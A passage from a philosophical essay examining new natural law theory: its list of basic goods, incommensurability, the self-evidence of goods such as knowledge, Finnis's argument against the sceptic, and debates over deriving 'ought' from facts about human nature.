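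That is plausible for severe pain, which can make it impossible to think or care about anything else, but less plausible for small pleasures. A woman takes a hot bath at the end of a calm day because the warmth is pleasant, and "it's pleasant" seems to end the questions about why she does it as well as "it's healthy" would. She may not have been tense, so relieving tension need not be her reason. By the theory's own method, pleasure is probably the strongest candidate for addition to the list.

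The dispute about bare life concerns people who can take part in no other good, such as a patient who will never regain consciousness. A critic can object that life is valuable only because it makes knowledge, friendship and other goods possible. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle reply that this view separates the person from the living body and treats the body as something the person merely uses. They reject that dualism and conclude that if the person is a living body, life is part of the person's own good.

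An objector does not need to be a dualist, however. She can agree that the patient is the living body in the bed and still doubt that staying alive benefits him, because what something is doesn't settle whether continuing in its condition is good for it. Finnis's 1980 definition of life gave her some support. He described life as every aspect of the vitality that, as Cordeiro Rodrigues quotes him, "puts a human being in good shape for self-determination", and an unconscious patient is not in good shape for that. Finnis later thought that this passage needed more explanation, because he holds that such a patient's life is a good. A defender can point to parents who grieve for a baby who lived only a few hours, and who do not think that the baby's life was merely a means that came to nothing. This supports the view that people value life in itself, though the parents may also be grieving for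 everything the child will miss.

Religion may belong on the list only if God exists, since an atheist can fairly say that harmony with a being who isn't there benefits no one. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle try to avoid this objection by defining the good broadly, so that it includes peace with "some nontheistic but more-than-human source of meaning and value". Finnis also argues that it matters to think correctly about whether the universe has such a source, even if it doesn't. But finding that it doesn't would be an instance of knowledge, and it is unclear what religion would add. Chappell's qualification "if God exists" seems more accurate, and an atheist could accept that harmony with God would be a good if it were possible. Grisez argues for God's existence from the existence of things that need not have existed and from the guidance that practical principles give people, not from the good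 of religion, which he treats as the fitting response to the source of both.

Leo White reports that many Thomists criticised Grisez for putting religion on the same level as play. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez replies in part that the good of religion is harmony with God, not God himself, and that this harmony is one human good among others. In 2001 he also argued that only religion can unify a whole life, because harmony with God could be at stake in any choice, while a commitment to knowledge has no bearing on many choices. On this view, religion is best suited to organising the other goods, but it is not better than they are.

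Marriage raises a different problem, because it looks like a combination of goods already on the list. Finnis argued this in 1980, saying that sex can be play, an expression of love or an attempt to have a child, and that people raise children for the sake of friendship and knowledge as well as life. He later decided that marriage has a point of its own, because the spouses' friendship and their having and raising children together form one shared life. Grisez says that people can marry for the sake of this communion and the parenthood that typically fulfils it.

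A critic may answer that other combinations also form a whole. The members of a string quartet have a friendship that they could not have without the music, but nobody lists quartet-playing as a basic good. A defender has to say that husband and wife are related differently, as possible parents together, and that this is more than a mixture of friendship and biology. The answer also matters for sexual ethics, which Tollefsen says new natural lawyers base partly on the claim that marriage is distinct from life and friendship. Someone who doubts their sexual ethics will therefore want a reason for the claim that does not depend on those ethics.

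### No common measure

Tollefsen explains incommensurability as the absence of any natural ranking on which one good offers all the good of another and more. The 1987 article makes two separate claims about incommensurability, which its three authors say they had sometimes confused.

Grisez, Finnis and Boyle argue that knowledge and friendship, as kinds of good, have no common measure, so it makes no sense to call either the better good. They say two goods could share a measure only if they were the same sort of thing or if both reduced to something more basic. In the first case they would not be different kinds of good, and in the second they would not be basic. The weak point is the assumption that ranking two goods requires a common measure, since people may be able to compare two things without measuring both on a single scale.

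The other claim is that options are incommensurable, meaning that each has some appeal the other lacks. Someone deciding between a holiday at the beach and one in the mountains may have the same reasons for both, such as rest and time with her family, but each holiday still has some appeal of its own. The same is true of moral choices. Adultery and fidelity each have some appeal not found in the other, although only fidelity is right, so incommensurable options need not be morally equal.

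The argument from free choice supports this second claim. It runs as follows:

1. When people choose freely between two options for reasons, each option offers them some benefit that the other does not.
2. If one option offered everything in the other and more, there would be no reason left to take the other, and so nothing to deliberate about.
3. People do make free choices between options.
4. So in those cases neither option contains all the good of the other.

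A shopper who finds the same kettle in the same shop at two prices can easily decide which to buy, but she may deliberate for a week over whether to spend an evening with her brother or at choir practice.

The argument for incommensurability depends on free choice being real, and Tollefsen notes that Boyle in particular made incommensurability central to defending the possibility of free choice. A defender therefore needs separate evidence for free choice, or the two claims will only support each other. Grisez argues that determinism defeats itself. When determinists tell people that they *should* accept determinism because it is the most reasonable view, they appeal to the good of knowing the truth and assume that their listeners can respond to that appeal or not. A determinist could answer that she is only presenting evidence, and that good evidence can persuade people who could not have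 resisted it. Even if Grisez is right about free choice, the argument for incommensurability is about options and does not directly show whether one kind of good outranks another.

In ordinary life, the theory lets people order the goods by their commitments. A scholar gives knowledge a higher priority than a nurse does, without thinking that it is worth more than health. In a review of Melissa Moschella's 2025 book *Ethics, Politics, and Natural Law*, published under the same title, Harms identifies the book's "vocation principle" as novel. Under this principle, people decide among goods by giving priority to the commitments they have already made.

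Some rankings do not seem to depend on anyone's commitments, though, and these are the hardest cases for the theory. If two people playing chess in a park saw a child fall into the pond and finished their game before helping, everyone would think they had done something badly wrong. The natural explanation is that a life is worth more than a game.

Grisez, Finnis and Boyle agree that the players must stop. They say that reason sets some priorities among a good person's interests before anyone makes a choice, but that these priorities are moral and do not depend on one good being better than another. The players would want strangers to leave a game to save the players' children, so it would be unfair of them not to do the same. The child would also lose her share in every good, while the players would lose an afternoon of chess. In 1980 Finnis had said that there is no objective hierarchy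 among the basic goods, but in 2011 he conceded a little more, preferring to say that there is no *single* one, since life is the most necessary of them as the precondition for the rest.

This reply is more plausible because life does not always come first. Mountaineers risk their lives for a climb, and many people think some of these risks are reasonable. If life as a kind of good outranked skilled performance, every dangerous climb would be a mistake. The pond case is clear because so much is at stake for the child and so little for the players.

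But this is itself a comparison, and it seems to come before the appeal to fairness. The players would want strangers to stop their game because they already think a drowning child matters more than an unfinished game. A defender can reply that neither option contains all the good of the other, since saving the child doesn't give the players the pleasure of a well-played ending. That is true, and the argument from free choice requires nothing more, but it doesn't follow that neither option is better. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle need that stronger claim when they deny that anyone can justify harming one person by weighing the good it would do for others, and the pond case counts against it.

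## How practical reason recognises a basic good

Asking what an action is for identifies candidate basic goods, but a person must still see that a candidate is worth having for its own sake. New natural lawyers hold that people see this by practical insight, an act of understanding that depends on experience but is not inferred from anything. Finnis uses knowledge as his main example, partly because anyone who reads his argument to find out whether it is sound is already pursuing knowledge.

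### From curiosity to a principle

A six-year-old boy notices that yesterday's puddle has gone and wants to know where the water went, though he has no use for the answer. Finnis calls this wish to know something for its own sake "curiosity". It needn't involve strong feeling and is often no more than taking an interest.

The boy asks his mother, who tells him that the water went into the air and that washing dries on the line for the same reason. After enough exchanges like this, he knows that questions have answers and that people can find them. This is a fact about what is possible, and he could know it without caring about it.

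At some point he also comes to see that finding out is worthwhile. Grisez describes this as a change of standpoint. People who reflect on their tendencies theoretically observe only that they have them and that some of their actions satisfy them. When they ask what to do, they see the object of a tendency as something to aim at. For the boy, finding out is now a reason to ask his next question, about magnets or about where birds sleep.

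Someone who wants the answer to one question and comes to see that knowledge is good understands that this applies to questions that have not occurred to him yet. It also applies to other people, since he can see that his sister is better off understanding something than being muddled about it. Grisez and colleagues say that the basic goods have no proper names attached, which is why a teacher can act for the sake of knowledge when only her pupils will learn anything. They add that people can choose to be egoists, but that this choice already presupposes the practical principles. This seems right about what people understand, but it is less clear that everyone thereby has a reason to act. A man could see that a stranger would be better off knowing Greek and still ask why he should help.

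The resulting principle is that knowledge is a good to be pursued and ignorance is to be avoided. People rarely state it. In Finnis's example, someone thinks it would be good to find out the truth about natural law, judges that a certain book will probably help, and decides to finish it even though it is tedious. The first thought is a particular version of the principle, and the person assumes the general version without stating it. Similarly, people who say "Too late!" assume, without saying so, that time cannot run backwards.

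The principle only makes the pursuit of knowledge intelligible, including pursuits that are unwise all things considered. It does not imply that everyone should study, that knowledge matters more than friendship, or that all truths are equally worth knowing. Finnis remarks that it is more worthwhile to know whether his book's claims are true than how many milligrams of ink a copy contains.

### Inclinations as data

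Grisez and colleagues deny that practical insights are "intuitions", meaning insights unrelated to any data. For goods like life and knowledge, they say, the data are people's natural dispositions as they experience them. Some are tendencies of a person's powers towards their own exercise, and others are emotional responses, including aversions.

The data for recognising the forms of harmony also include what people have already willed. Suppose two brothers open a café together and keep quarrelling about the hours. Each wants the café to succeed and finds that the quarrelling frustrates his efforts. From this they can see that getting on with each other is worthwhile, and not only because it helps the business.

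Finnis later became more cautious about the role of inclinations. In 1980 he had written that, for Aquinas, practical reasoning begins when people experience their nature from the inside, in the form of their inclinations. In 2011 he called this inaccurate and said it was far from clear that the data practical reasoning starts from must include inclinations that come before any understanding. He quoted the philosopher Stephen Brock, who asks whether a child cannot understand the good of the union of man and woman before feeling any urge towards it. The example is persuasive. A girl of eight can see, by watching her grandparents, that they have something good in their marriage.

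Some inclinations also come after insight. Finnis thinks of the will as a person's responsiveness to goods they understand, and in a later reply he warns that "attraction" is a hazardous model for how reason and will work. The boy with the puddle is curious before he understands that knowledge is good, but his later willingness to work through a difficult book about evaporation is a response to that understanding.

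### What the insight is not

The principle is not innate. Finnis points out that a newborn child has presumably not felt the urge to question or connected a question with its answer, and so could not see the value of truth.

People recognise a basic good through insight into their experience, however, not by generalising from it as a sample. A child who has counted five beads from left to right and then from right to left may see that the order makes no difference to the total, without testing more rows. Finnis refers to Aristotle's account of how people reach first principles through insight into what they observe and remember, an account that Aquinas extended to practical principles.

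For the same reason, nobody can establish a basic good by surveying what people want. Finnis says that even if everyone wanted, praised and pursued knowledge, it would not follow that knowledge was good. The lives of Socrates and Galileo can show people possibilities they would barely glimpse through their own curiosity. But it would be circular to argue that knowledge is good because great people valued it, since we judge those people great partly because we already value the knowledge they had.

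The insight that something is a basic good is not a feeling of certainty. A gambler on a winning streak may feel certain that he will win his next bet. Finnis holds that people use self-evident principles to judge such feelings, and to dismiss some of them as irrational.

Finnis also thinks that the psychological origin of curiosity is irrelevant to whether truth is worth having. He compares this to how we would assess some psychologists' suggestion that curiosity is a form of sexual desire. We would look at their evidence, not at the urges that led them to the theory. The comparison is imperfect, because the psychologists' theory can be checked against evidence, while an insight into a basic good has no separate evidence behind it. If someone could show that people would find knowledge worthwhile whether or not it was, that would be a reason to trust the insight less.

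Finnis denies that the insight is an inference from facts. Someone who didn't know that questions can have answers could not see that answers are worth having, but this knowledge is a precondition of the insight, not a premise. Finnis admitted in 2011 that he should have made clear that by "inferred" he meant deduced from some prior and better-known proposition. Derivationists, who hold that one can infer the goods from an account of human nature, dispute even this narrower claim.

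### Self-evident in itself and self-evident to us

For Aquinas, a proposition is self-evident in itself when its predicate belongs to the nature of its subject, so nothing further is needed to connect them. It is self-evident to us only if we understand the subject well enough to see this. His example is "Man is rational", which is self-evident in itself but not to someone who does not know what a human being is. Grisez explains that a proposition is self-evident in the first sense if nobody could derive it from something more basic, and in the second if we recognise this and so don't waste effort trying.

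A person can also understand a basic good only in part. In Grisez's rust example, a child who knows that rust forms on metal has already grasped one self-evident truth about it, even if she does not yet know that it is an oxide. Understanding of a good can grow in the same way. Grisez and colleagues say that scientists act on the same principle as they did when they were curious children, but now understand more deeply how knowing fulfils a person. People also knew that health was worth protecting long before they knew any biology.

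In *What Good is John Finnis?*, McCall (2020) argues from his reading of Aquinas that the human goods are self-evident only to people who already know the definition of a human being as a rational, sentient, living and bodily substance. He holds that people learn this definition by theoretical reasoning, so recognising the goods depends on theoretical study. He points out that Aquinas himself treats "man" as a term that not everyone understands.

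Grisez answers that Aquinas introduces the distinction only to make clear which sense he has in mind, and then turns to what everyone grasps. He thinks the precepts in the article are self-evident to everybody, though he allows exceptions elsewhere, such as the precept that God should be loved above all. His interpretation fits better with Aquinas's view that everyone knows the most general principles of the natural law, since few people could define a human being as McCall requires.

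Aquinas's distinction also explains why people can dispute a self-evident truth. They may lack the relevant experience or misunderstand the terms. Someone who denies that knowledge is good in itself may only be denying that every fact is worth learning, or that scholars live better lives than farmers, and Finnis would deny both too.

Finnis compares the goods with the norms that scientists and historians follow when they weigh evidence, to show that self-evident principles need not be obvious in every way. One of these norms is to prefer theories that are simple, predict well and explain a lot. Nobody can demonstrate it without relying on norms of the same kind. People can follow it without stating it, and may state it badly when they try. Its point is also hard to see without some experience of inquiry. Finnis claims that the principle about knowledge is self-evident in the same respects.

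### The argument against the sceptic

For knowledge, unlike the other goods, Finnis thinks he can also show that anyone who argues that it is not a good refutes herself. He relies on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's classification of self-refuting statements. Some refute themselves by their content, such as "It can be proved that nothing can be proved". Others clash only with the way in which someone presents them. For example, "I am not singing" is false when sung but can be true when written. A third kind, such as "I do not exist", clashes with any assertion of it. Finnis puts "Knowledge is not a good" in this third group.

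He first made the argument in 1977. Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, reproduces it line by line and tests it. Without the purely logical steps, the argument is as follows.

1. A sceptic seriously asserts that truth is not a good worth pursuing or knowing.
2. Anyone who seriously asserts something believes it.
3. She also believes that it is worth asserting.
4. She believes that it is worth asserting because it is true.
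5. So she believes that truth is a good worth pursuing or knowing.
6. She is therefore committed to two inconsistent beliefs, one from step 2 and the other from step 5.

Step 2 holds as long as the assertion is serious. A student who defends the sceptical motion in a debating competition need not believe it, and Finnis allows that people can toy with the idea.

Step 3 is also plausible. Brandon accepts it because there is something odd about asserting a thing while adding that it is not worth asserting. He also accepts step 4, at least for people in an ideally serious discussion.

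Step 4 is ambiguous, though, in a way that matters for whether knowledge is *basic*. Suppose a woman tells her friend not to borrow money for a history degree, because knowledge isn't worth having for its own sake. She believes this, and she cares whether it is true because a false warning would not help him avoid debt. She values this truth as a means, which is consistent with what she told him. The argument refutes a sceptic who denies that truth has any value, even as a means, but few people hold that view. It also has some force against a philosopher who denies that knowledge is good in itself and whose only motive for saying so is to get the matter right.

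Brandon's own objection is to step 5. The sceptic is committed to thinking that at least one truth is worth knowing, but it does not follow that truth in general is. He thinks the abstract noun "truth" hides this gap because it does not specify whether the claim is about some truths or all of them. Finnis needs the general claim. He says that, for any proposition, it is better to believe it if it is true than if it is false. Brandon thinks nobody is committed to that merely by joining a discussion.

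Finnis could answer that if the sceptic cares about her claim because it is true, she has the same kind of reason to care about any other truth, though usually a weaker one. But truth may be only a condition of her interest, not the reason for it. A man who wants an accurate map of Leeds to get around the city need not value accurate maps of other places. He wants this map to be accurate because an inaccurate one would not help him.

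Even if every step were sound, the argument would not show that knowledge is good. Anyone who says "I do not exist" makes the statement false by speaking, but someone who says that knowledge is not a good shows at most that *she* values truth, and she could be wrong to value it. Finnis accepts much of this. He says that the argument does not show the value of knowledge to be objective or self-evident, only that counter-arguments fail. As *What Good is Truth?* (2015) summarises the position, sceptics exclude themselves from genuine debate about the value of truth, but this alone does not establish that value.

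Finnis's claim that counter-arguments fail is too strong. A sceptic could assert nothing of her own and try to show that her opponent's beliefs imply that knowledge is worthless, which would be a problem for her opponent whatever she herself believed. Finnis replies that a sceptic who asserts nothing may be coherent, but that rationality requires more than coherence. That may be a fair criticism of the sceptic, but it does not answer her argument.

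The argument does not extend to most of the other goods, and Finnis does not claim that it does. A hermit can assert that friendship is worthless without relying on friendship, and a person can deny the value of play without playing. The best candidate for an extension is probably practical reasonableness, because someone who gives people reasons to stop guiding their lives by reason is asking them to be guided by reason, which she says is pointless. For life, Grisez and colleagues rely instead on their argument against dualism, which needs a theory of what persons are.

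### Disagreement about the list

New natural lawyers have published several different lists of basic goods, which is surprising if people simply see that certain things are good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murphy says that such differences are to be expected. On the inclinationist view, people show an implicit knowledge of the goods in what they pursue, and a philosopher then has to put this knowledge into words in an illuminating way. Philosophers can disagree about how to do this, just as grammarians can disagree about how to describe a language they all speak fluently.

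Finnis also cites surveys of anthropological research. He reports that all societies show some concern for human life, teach their young things that are not immediately useful, know friendship, value play, and have some form of religion. According to Cordeiro Rodrigues, the critic Russell Hittinger sees this appeal to anthropology as a sign of weakness, since truly self-evident goods would need no such support. The legal philosopher Robert George, who defends the theory, replies that such findings serve only to rebut doubts. If many cultures knew nothing of friendship, for example, we would have reason to doubt that it was a basic good.

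George's reply is reasonable, but he can't entirely separate rebuttal from support. If the absence of friendship from many cultures would be evidence against its being a basic good, then its presence in every culture must be at least slight evidence that it is one. New natural lawyers could accept this, because evidence for a truth does not make it less self-evident to someone who sees it directly.

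Murphy's explanation works well for disagreements about grouping, such as whether aesthetic experience belongs with knowledge. It works less well for pleasure or marriage, where careful people who understand the terms reach opposite conclusions. Grisez and colleagues suggest that people may go wrong, at least about the forms of harmony, because immoral choices can affect how they understand such goods. For example, people may come to think of religion as a way to get a god to go along with what they already want. This surely happens, but each side in a dispute can accuse the other of it.

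Insight alone therefore cannot settle these disputes. Grisez and his colleagues also offer what they call "dialectical" arguments, which relate the claim that something is a basic good to other things people know, but do not prove it. One is that anthropologists can study every culture because they find in each one ways of staying alive, handing on knowledge and keeping the peace. These arguments make the list as a whole more plausible, but they do not help much with the disputed goods on it.

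### Inclinations to power and cruelty

People are inclined toward many things that no one lists as basic goods. Murphy observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people seem at least as strongly drawn to power and prestige as to theoretical knowledge and aesthetic enjoyment. If inclinations lead us to the basic goods, there must be some way to determine which inclinations do so.

Finnis argues that reason selects among our inclinations. He does not try to justify the goods by deducing them from inclinations, so he need not show that curiosity is more natural than cruelty. A man may feel an urge to humiliate a colleague in a meeting and also an urge to understand her proposal, but on reflection he can see a point only in understanding the proposal.

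He also suggests that some people's cruelty may be a distorted pursuit of freedom and self-determination, because they feel real to themselves only when they have others completely in their power. Greed may begin with a desire for a genuine good, or for something useful like food, and become fixed on having it exclusively. Where no such explanation is available, he says, the urge is as baffling as a demand for a plate of mud for no reason.

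Power fits this account fairly easily because people usually want it for what they can do with it. A mayor can reasonably want power to build a bridge, but one who wants it for no further purpose resembles a miser. Grisez and colleagues similarly treat winning as an intelligible good but not a basic one.

Prestige is a harder case. A pianist who loves applause would probably be dismayed to learn that the audience had been clapping for a recording. This suggests she really wants to play well and have people recognise it, which involves skilled performance and a kind of harmony with others. But some people are happy with fame they have not earned, and for them the applause seems to be the final reason. The theory implies that they are mistaken about what is worth having.

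Murphy suggests that natural lawyers could correct the results of inclinationism by also using derivationism, since a theory of human nature might give them a principled reason to exclude prestige and cruelty. He notes, though, that Brock doubts whether the objection has much force. The suggestion is attractive, but new natural lawyers would have to let theoretical knowledge overrule practical insight where the two conflicted.

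Without such help, we have to rely on insight alone to tell which urges are directed at basic goods. We find curiosity intelligible because we already see that knowledge is good, so Finnis's claim that cruelty needs an explanation and curiosity does not is hardly independent evidence that this insight is reliable. Finnis has a good reply to the charge that he infers the goods from people's urges, but he has given no separate reason to trust the insight that sorts those urges.

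### Whether "self-evident" ends the argument too soon

McCall complains that Finnis merely posits the goods "willy-nilly". Finnis does use the phrase, but to mean "whether I like it or not". He asks whether he is not compelled, willy-nilly, to admit that knowledge is better than ignorance. McCall also quotes Finnis as though he thought that nobody formulates self-evident principles reflectively, but Finnis's point is that people can follow a principle without having formulated it. McCall's complaint does not depend on these quotations, however, because it is that someone who does not find a good self-evident has no argument to examine.

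Lee (2020), in *The Conceptions of Self-Evidence in the Finnis Reconstruction of Natural Law*, argues that Finnis mixes two incompatible ideas of self-evidence. One is the medieval idea that some propositions are known through themselves. The other comes from modern mathematics, especially David Hilbert's geometry. Lee thinks Finnis claims self-evidence in the first sense but defends that claim by appealing to the second.

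Lee's criticism is only partly fair. Finnis mentions geometry briefly, and he himself notes that modern geometers choose axioms for the systems they generate, not because the axioms are self-evident. His main comparison is with the norms for weighing evidence. Lee also takes him to think that denying a basic good would be illogical, but Finnis says that people can meaningfully deny the norms of evidence, because they are not principles of logic. Lee is right, however, that formal geometry does not support the claim that friendship or play is good.

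The best defence of self-evidence is that every justification has to stop somewhere. Cordeiro Rodrigues considers the objection that claims about value have no evidence, because only what people can observe with their senses counts as evidence. But nobody has observed that rule with their senses, so anyone who relies on it is relying on a principle without observable evidence. George adds that a person who cannot see any point in knowing things will not be convinced by being told that human beings naturally seek knowledge.

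This shows that self-evident starting points are legitimate in general, but not that any particular one is true. Duellists once thought it obvious that an insult to their honour was worth a life. The comparison with the norms for weighing evidence is also closer for some goods than for others. People who reject those norms can no longer take part in inquiry, and the same is nearly true of people who reject the value of truth. People who see no value in religion or play can still reason about everything else as well as before.

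If someone sees no point in painting, a friend who loves it can take him to a gallery and show him what to look for. On this theory, the value of painting is self-evident, but he may lack only the experience he needs to see it. If he looks carefully for years and still sees nothing, they may disagree about whether he is missing something or there was nothing to see. Neither can use the claim of self-evidence to show that the other is wrong.

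## Whether the goods can be deduced from facts about human nature

New natural lawyers hold that we cannot deduce what is good for humans from facts about human nature. If two friends disagree about the value of painting, for example, neither can settle the matter by establishing what kind of being a human is and deducing that painting is good for such a being whether or not the other sees any point in it. The same applies to knowledge and friendship. In 1980 Finnis wrote that natural lawyers had not shown that they could derive ethical norms from facts, and that they had no need to.

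### The argument against deduction

Grisez gave the argument in 1965. With its premises spelled out, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A conclusion that directs action follows only from premises that include something that directs action.
2. Statements about human nature, taken theoretically, describe what human beings are like and direct no action.
3. So no conclusion that directs action follows from statements about human nature alone.
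4. To recognise a basic good as a reason for acting is to accept a directive, for example that knowledge is to be pursued.
5. So nobody can deduce the basic goods, as reasons for acting, from statements about human nature alone.

Premise 1 applies the general logical rule that a valid argument's conclusion cannot introduce something its premises lack. The rule has trivial exceptions. For example, "It is raining" entails "Either it is raining or you ought to sing", which contains an "ought". But someone who accepts this conclusion only because it is raining has no reason to sing, so the exception doesn't help anyone derive a real directive.

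Grisez drew on the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who had criticized what he took to be Aquinas's theory for deriving norms from facts, including facts about what God wills. Grisez thought Nielsen had misread Aquinas but that his criticism succeeded entirely against the textbook version of Aquinas's theory. Grisez gave his own example of a man who learns that God punishes thieves. The man can deduce that he will suffer if he steals, but this gives him a reason not to steal only because he also accepts that horrible consequences should be avoided. Hardly anyone would bother to state that principle, so it is easy to think that the facts alone gave him the reason.

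### Roses and bindweed

Grisez accepts that nature has an "ought" of its own. Since he thinks that every active thing has a direction, he allows that in spring we can conclude from the weather and our knowledge of plants that the roses ought to bloom soon. He also allows that titanium ought to be useful for building supersonic aircraft, given its properties and what the engineers need. He thinks these inferences are intelligible but do nothing to explain moral judgments. If the roses fail to bloom, either the gardener's expectation was mistaken or something is wrong with the roses, and neither conclusion gives anyone guidance about what to do.

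Michael Pakaluk (2013), in *Some Observations on Natural Law*, argues that "ought" statements can be plain statements of fact. He relies on Aquinas's idea that some things are necessary for an end, as food is necessary for life and a horse for a journey. A young plant's end is growth, and it cannot grow without water, so we can say that it needs to have, must have, is to have or ought to have water. Pakaluk thinks all four express the same necessity. He suspects that Hume's gap looks convincing because people silently treat every "ought" as a command, which can't follow from a fact as another fact can.

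That diagnosis does not fit Grisez, who denied that the first practical principles are commands. Pakaluk's example is still better than the roses, because it separates what a thing needs from what we expect to happen to it. In a drought nobody expects the plant to get water, but it ought to have some, in Pakaluk's sense of "ought".

But a need does not by itself give anyone a reason to act. The bindweed strangling a gardener's beans ought to have water in the same sense as the beans, yet the gardener has no reason to water it. Pakaluk partly allows for this. He says that someone looking after a plant ought to water it *if* that is his good, and that a mother ought to see that her child is nurtured if the child's well-being is one of her ends. In both cases the need becomes a reason because of an end someone already has.

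Most attempts to deduce the human goods from human nature depend on a difference between people's own needs and those of other living things. People can ignore what bindweed needs, but it is harder to see how they could be indifferent to what they need themselves.

### From a capacity to a reason

For knowledge, the rival deduction goes like this.

1. Human beings have a capacity to know things.
2. Exercising this capacity completes them.
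3. So knowing things is good for them.
4. So knowledge is to be pursued.

Line 1 is an ordinary fact, which one can establish by watching children for an afternoon.

Line 2 is more difficult because "completes" is ambiguous. If it means only that an idle capacity becomes active, line 2 is true, but the same is true of people's capacities to lie, bear grudges and become addicted to things, so line 3 doesn't follow. If it means that a person becomes a fuller or better human being, line 3 does follow, but listing human capacities isn't enough to establish line 2. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murphy accepts that derivationists have to explain how we know what counts as the actualisation of a human capacity.

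Perhaps they can. A zoologist with no practical interest in foxes can tell that a lame fox is in worse condition than a healthy one, so it seems possible to judge theoretically whether a creature is doing well or badly. If line 3 can be established in this way, it means that knowledge is good for human beings in the sense in which water is good for bindweed.

Line 4 is the first step in the argument that directs action. In *The Naturalistic Fallacy and Natural Law Methodology*, the philosopher W. Matthews Grant distinguishes two meanings of "good" in arguments of this type. It can mean the end of a natural tendency or process of development, or it can mean what ought to be done or pursued. Line 3 supports only a claim about natural ends, so it does not establish the claim in line 4 about what to pursue.

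Grant describes two ways of closing the gap. A derivationist can add the premise that human beings ought to pursue the ends to which they are naturally inclined. The argument is then valid, but one of its premises contains an "ought." Alternatively, one can see without inference that knowledge, the end of a natural tendency, is also something to pursue. Grant notes that Finnis and Grisez prefer this second route, the practical insight they describe.

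A deeply depressed man may agree that learning and company complete human beings, himself included, and still see no point in either. He is missing something, but he isn't contradicting himself, as he would be if line 4 followed from line 3 by logic alone.

### Natural ends as facts about the good

Henry Veatch, an American philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle, thought the worry about "is" and "ought" was misplaced, and attributed it to Finnis's and Grisez's "Oxbridge superstitions". As Grant explains his position, people find a gap between facts and values because they think of a nature as a fixed set of properties, like those of a triangle, with nothing left to achieve. But living things develop, so an account of what a human being is must include what human beings can become. Veatch held that they are obliged by nature to try to become it. In his words, "the very 'is' of human nature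 already has its 'ought' contained within it".

Anthony Lisska defended a similar view in a 1996 book, which Murphy's entry cites as an example of derivationism. In *Is Ethical Naturalism Possible in Thomas Aquinas?*, he begins with the difference between laws and coincidences. If you mixed an acid and a base, you would get a salt and water, but a chair brought into a room full of blue chairs need not be blue. He concludes that things belong to natural kinds with necessary properties. Humans, as a kind, have dispositions to live, to sense and to reason. The human good is the development of these dispositions, so value is not added to the facts. Lisska thinks that Hume and Moore never considered dispositional properties. He draws moral and legal conclusions from them, for example that people have a right to the truth because only true propositions develop the disposition to know.

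Grant answers both Lisska and Veatch by pointing to the ambiguity in "good". Lisska argues that it is incoherent to ask whether the fulfilment of a disposition is good, since that is what "good" means. He is right if the word is defined this way, but the definition does not settle whether anyone is to pursue the fulfilment. Veatch adds the direction to pursue it by using the word "incumbent", but without an argument. The definition is also too broad as it stands, since sugar has a disposition to dissolve but dissolving is not good for it.

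George, defending the new natural lawyers, said that Veatch's claim about "is" and "ought" was "not flatly wrong; it is just muddled". Grant is more generous, and thinks one can accept that an adequate account of human nature must mention what human beings ought to be, as long as one doesn't claim to have deduced this from premises that leave it out. On that view, Veatch may be right that a complete account of human nature would include what human beings ought to be, but wrong about how anyone could come to know it.

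In *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, Oderberg (2010) avoids the problem with sugar by limiting flourishing to living things. Stones and electrons have characteristic activities, but only something that acts on itself, as a plant does when it feeds and grows, can do well or badly. He also rejects deriving values from bare facts, because he denies that there are any bare facts. In his view natural goodness is "as real as natural viscosity", and any accurate description of the living world already includes it. He objects that Grisez, Boyle and Finnis adopted Hume's picture of a world without values when they wrote in 1987 that the moral "ought" cannot be derived from the "is" of theoretical truth.

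Premise 2 of the argument against deduction requires only that theoretical truths direct no action, not that they be free of values, so this objection does not refute it. A vet who knows what harms a tapeworm can use that knowledge to kill it, even though the harm is as real as Oderberg thinks. Oderberg could therefore be right that nature is full of facts about what is good and bad for things, but something further would still be needed to make such a fact a reason to act.

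He could reply that people's relation to their own good differs from a vet's relation to a tapeworm's good. That seems correct, and it explains why facts about human nature matter so much to people who already want to know how to live. But those people have already begun to reason practically, and Grisez thinks the direction comes from practical reasoning.

Oderberg's criticism does bring out a limitation of the argument. If the new natural lawyers use "theoretical" to mean "not directing action", premise 2 is true almost by definition. The argument then shows something about what we can deduce from human nature described in a certain way, but very little about human nature itself.

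### When the "ought" depends on a desire

McInerny thought it was easy to get from facts to an "ought". For example, being overweight is unhealthy and Joe weighs 250 pounds, so Joe ought to diet. Grant replies that this argument is missing a premise, and that the meaning of its conclusion depends on which premise we add. If we add that Joe *ought* to look after his health, the conclusion holds whatever Joe wants, but we have already assumed an "ought". If we add only that he *wants* to be healthy, the "ought" in the conclusion depends on that desire. Grant thinks that this conditional kind of "ought" does follow from facts alone.

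One could build a natural law theory entirely from conditional "oughts". The argument would be that all human beings by nature want to be happy, that certain ways of acting are necessary for happiness, and that all human beings therefore ought to act in those ways. Grant finds something like this in lectures by Janet Smith, who defends Catholic teaching on contraception partly by arguing that contraception damages marriages. On this argument, anyone who wants a happy marriage ought to avoid contraception. Her claims about marriage are controversial, but a theory of this form need not be subjective, because if everyone wants happiness, its precepts apply to everyone.

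Grant thinks a theory made of conditional "oughts" has difficulty explaining why we ought not to harm other people. Suppose a doctor is curious about what certain toxins do to the immune system and could test them on his patients without getting caught. To explain why he ought not to, the theory has to show that he needs his patients' happiness in order to achieve his own. Grant thinks this might be possible but would be hard without appealing to revelation.

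It is also doubtful that a conditional "ought" directs anyone by itself. Grisez argued in 1965 that people who offer "if you wish to be happy" as a rational ground for acting presuppose that happiness should be pursued. Suppose a compulsive gambler wants to keep playing and can do so only by borrowing from a loan shark. Borrowing is necessary for what he wants, but few people would conclude that he ought to borrow. There is a sense in which he "ought" to, but in that sense the word only reports a means to an end, much as it reports a tendency in the case of the roses. Joe's "ought" sounds more like guidance because we already think that health is worth having.

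Another possibility is that theoretical knowledge presents an end and the will supplies the direction toward it. Douglas Flippen, a critic whom Grisez discusses, agreed that people have to know an end before they can will it but denied that this knowledge is wholly practical. Grisez held that it must be directive from the beginning because otherwise, as he argued in his 1965 article, the first movement of desire would have no rational principle behind it. An opponent can answer that the will is by nature drawn to whatever a person recognises as good, so it needs no separate instruction. This alternative is coherent and close to what many readers of Aquinas believe, but it places the direction in the will and still does not deduce it from facts about human nature.

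### Bridge principles

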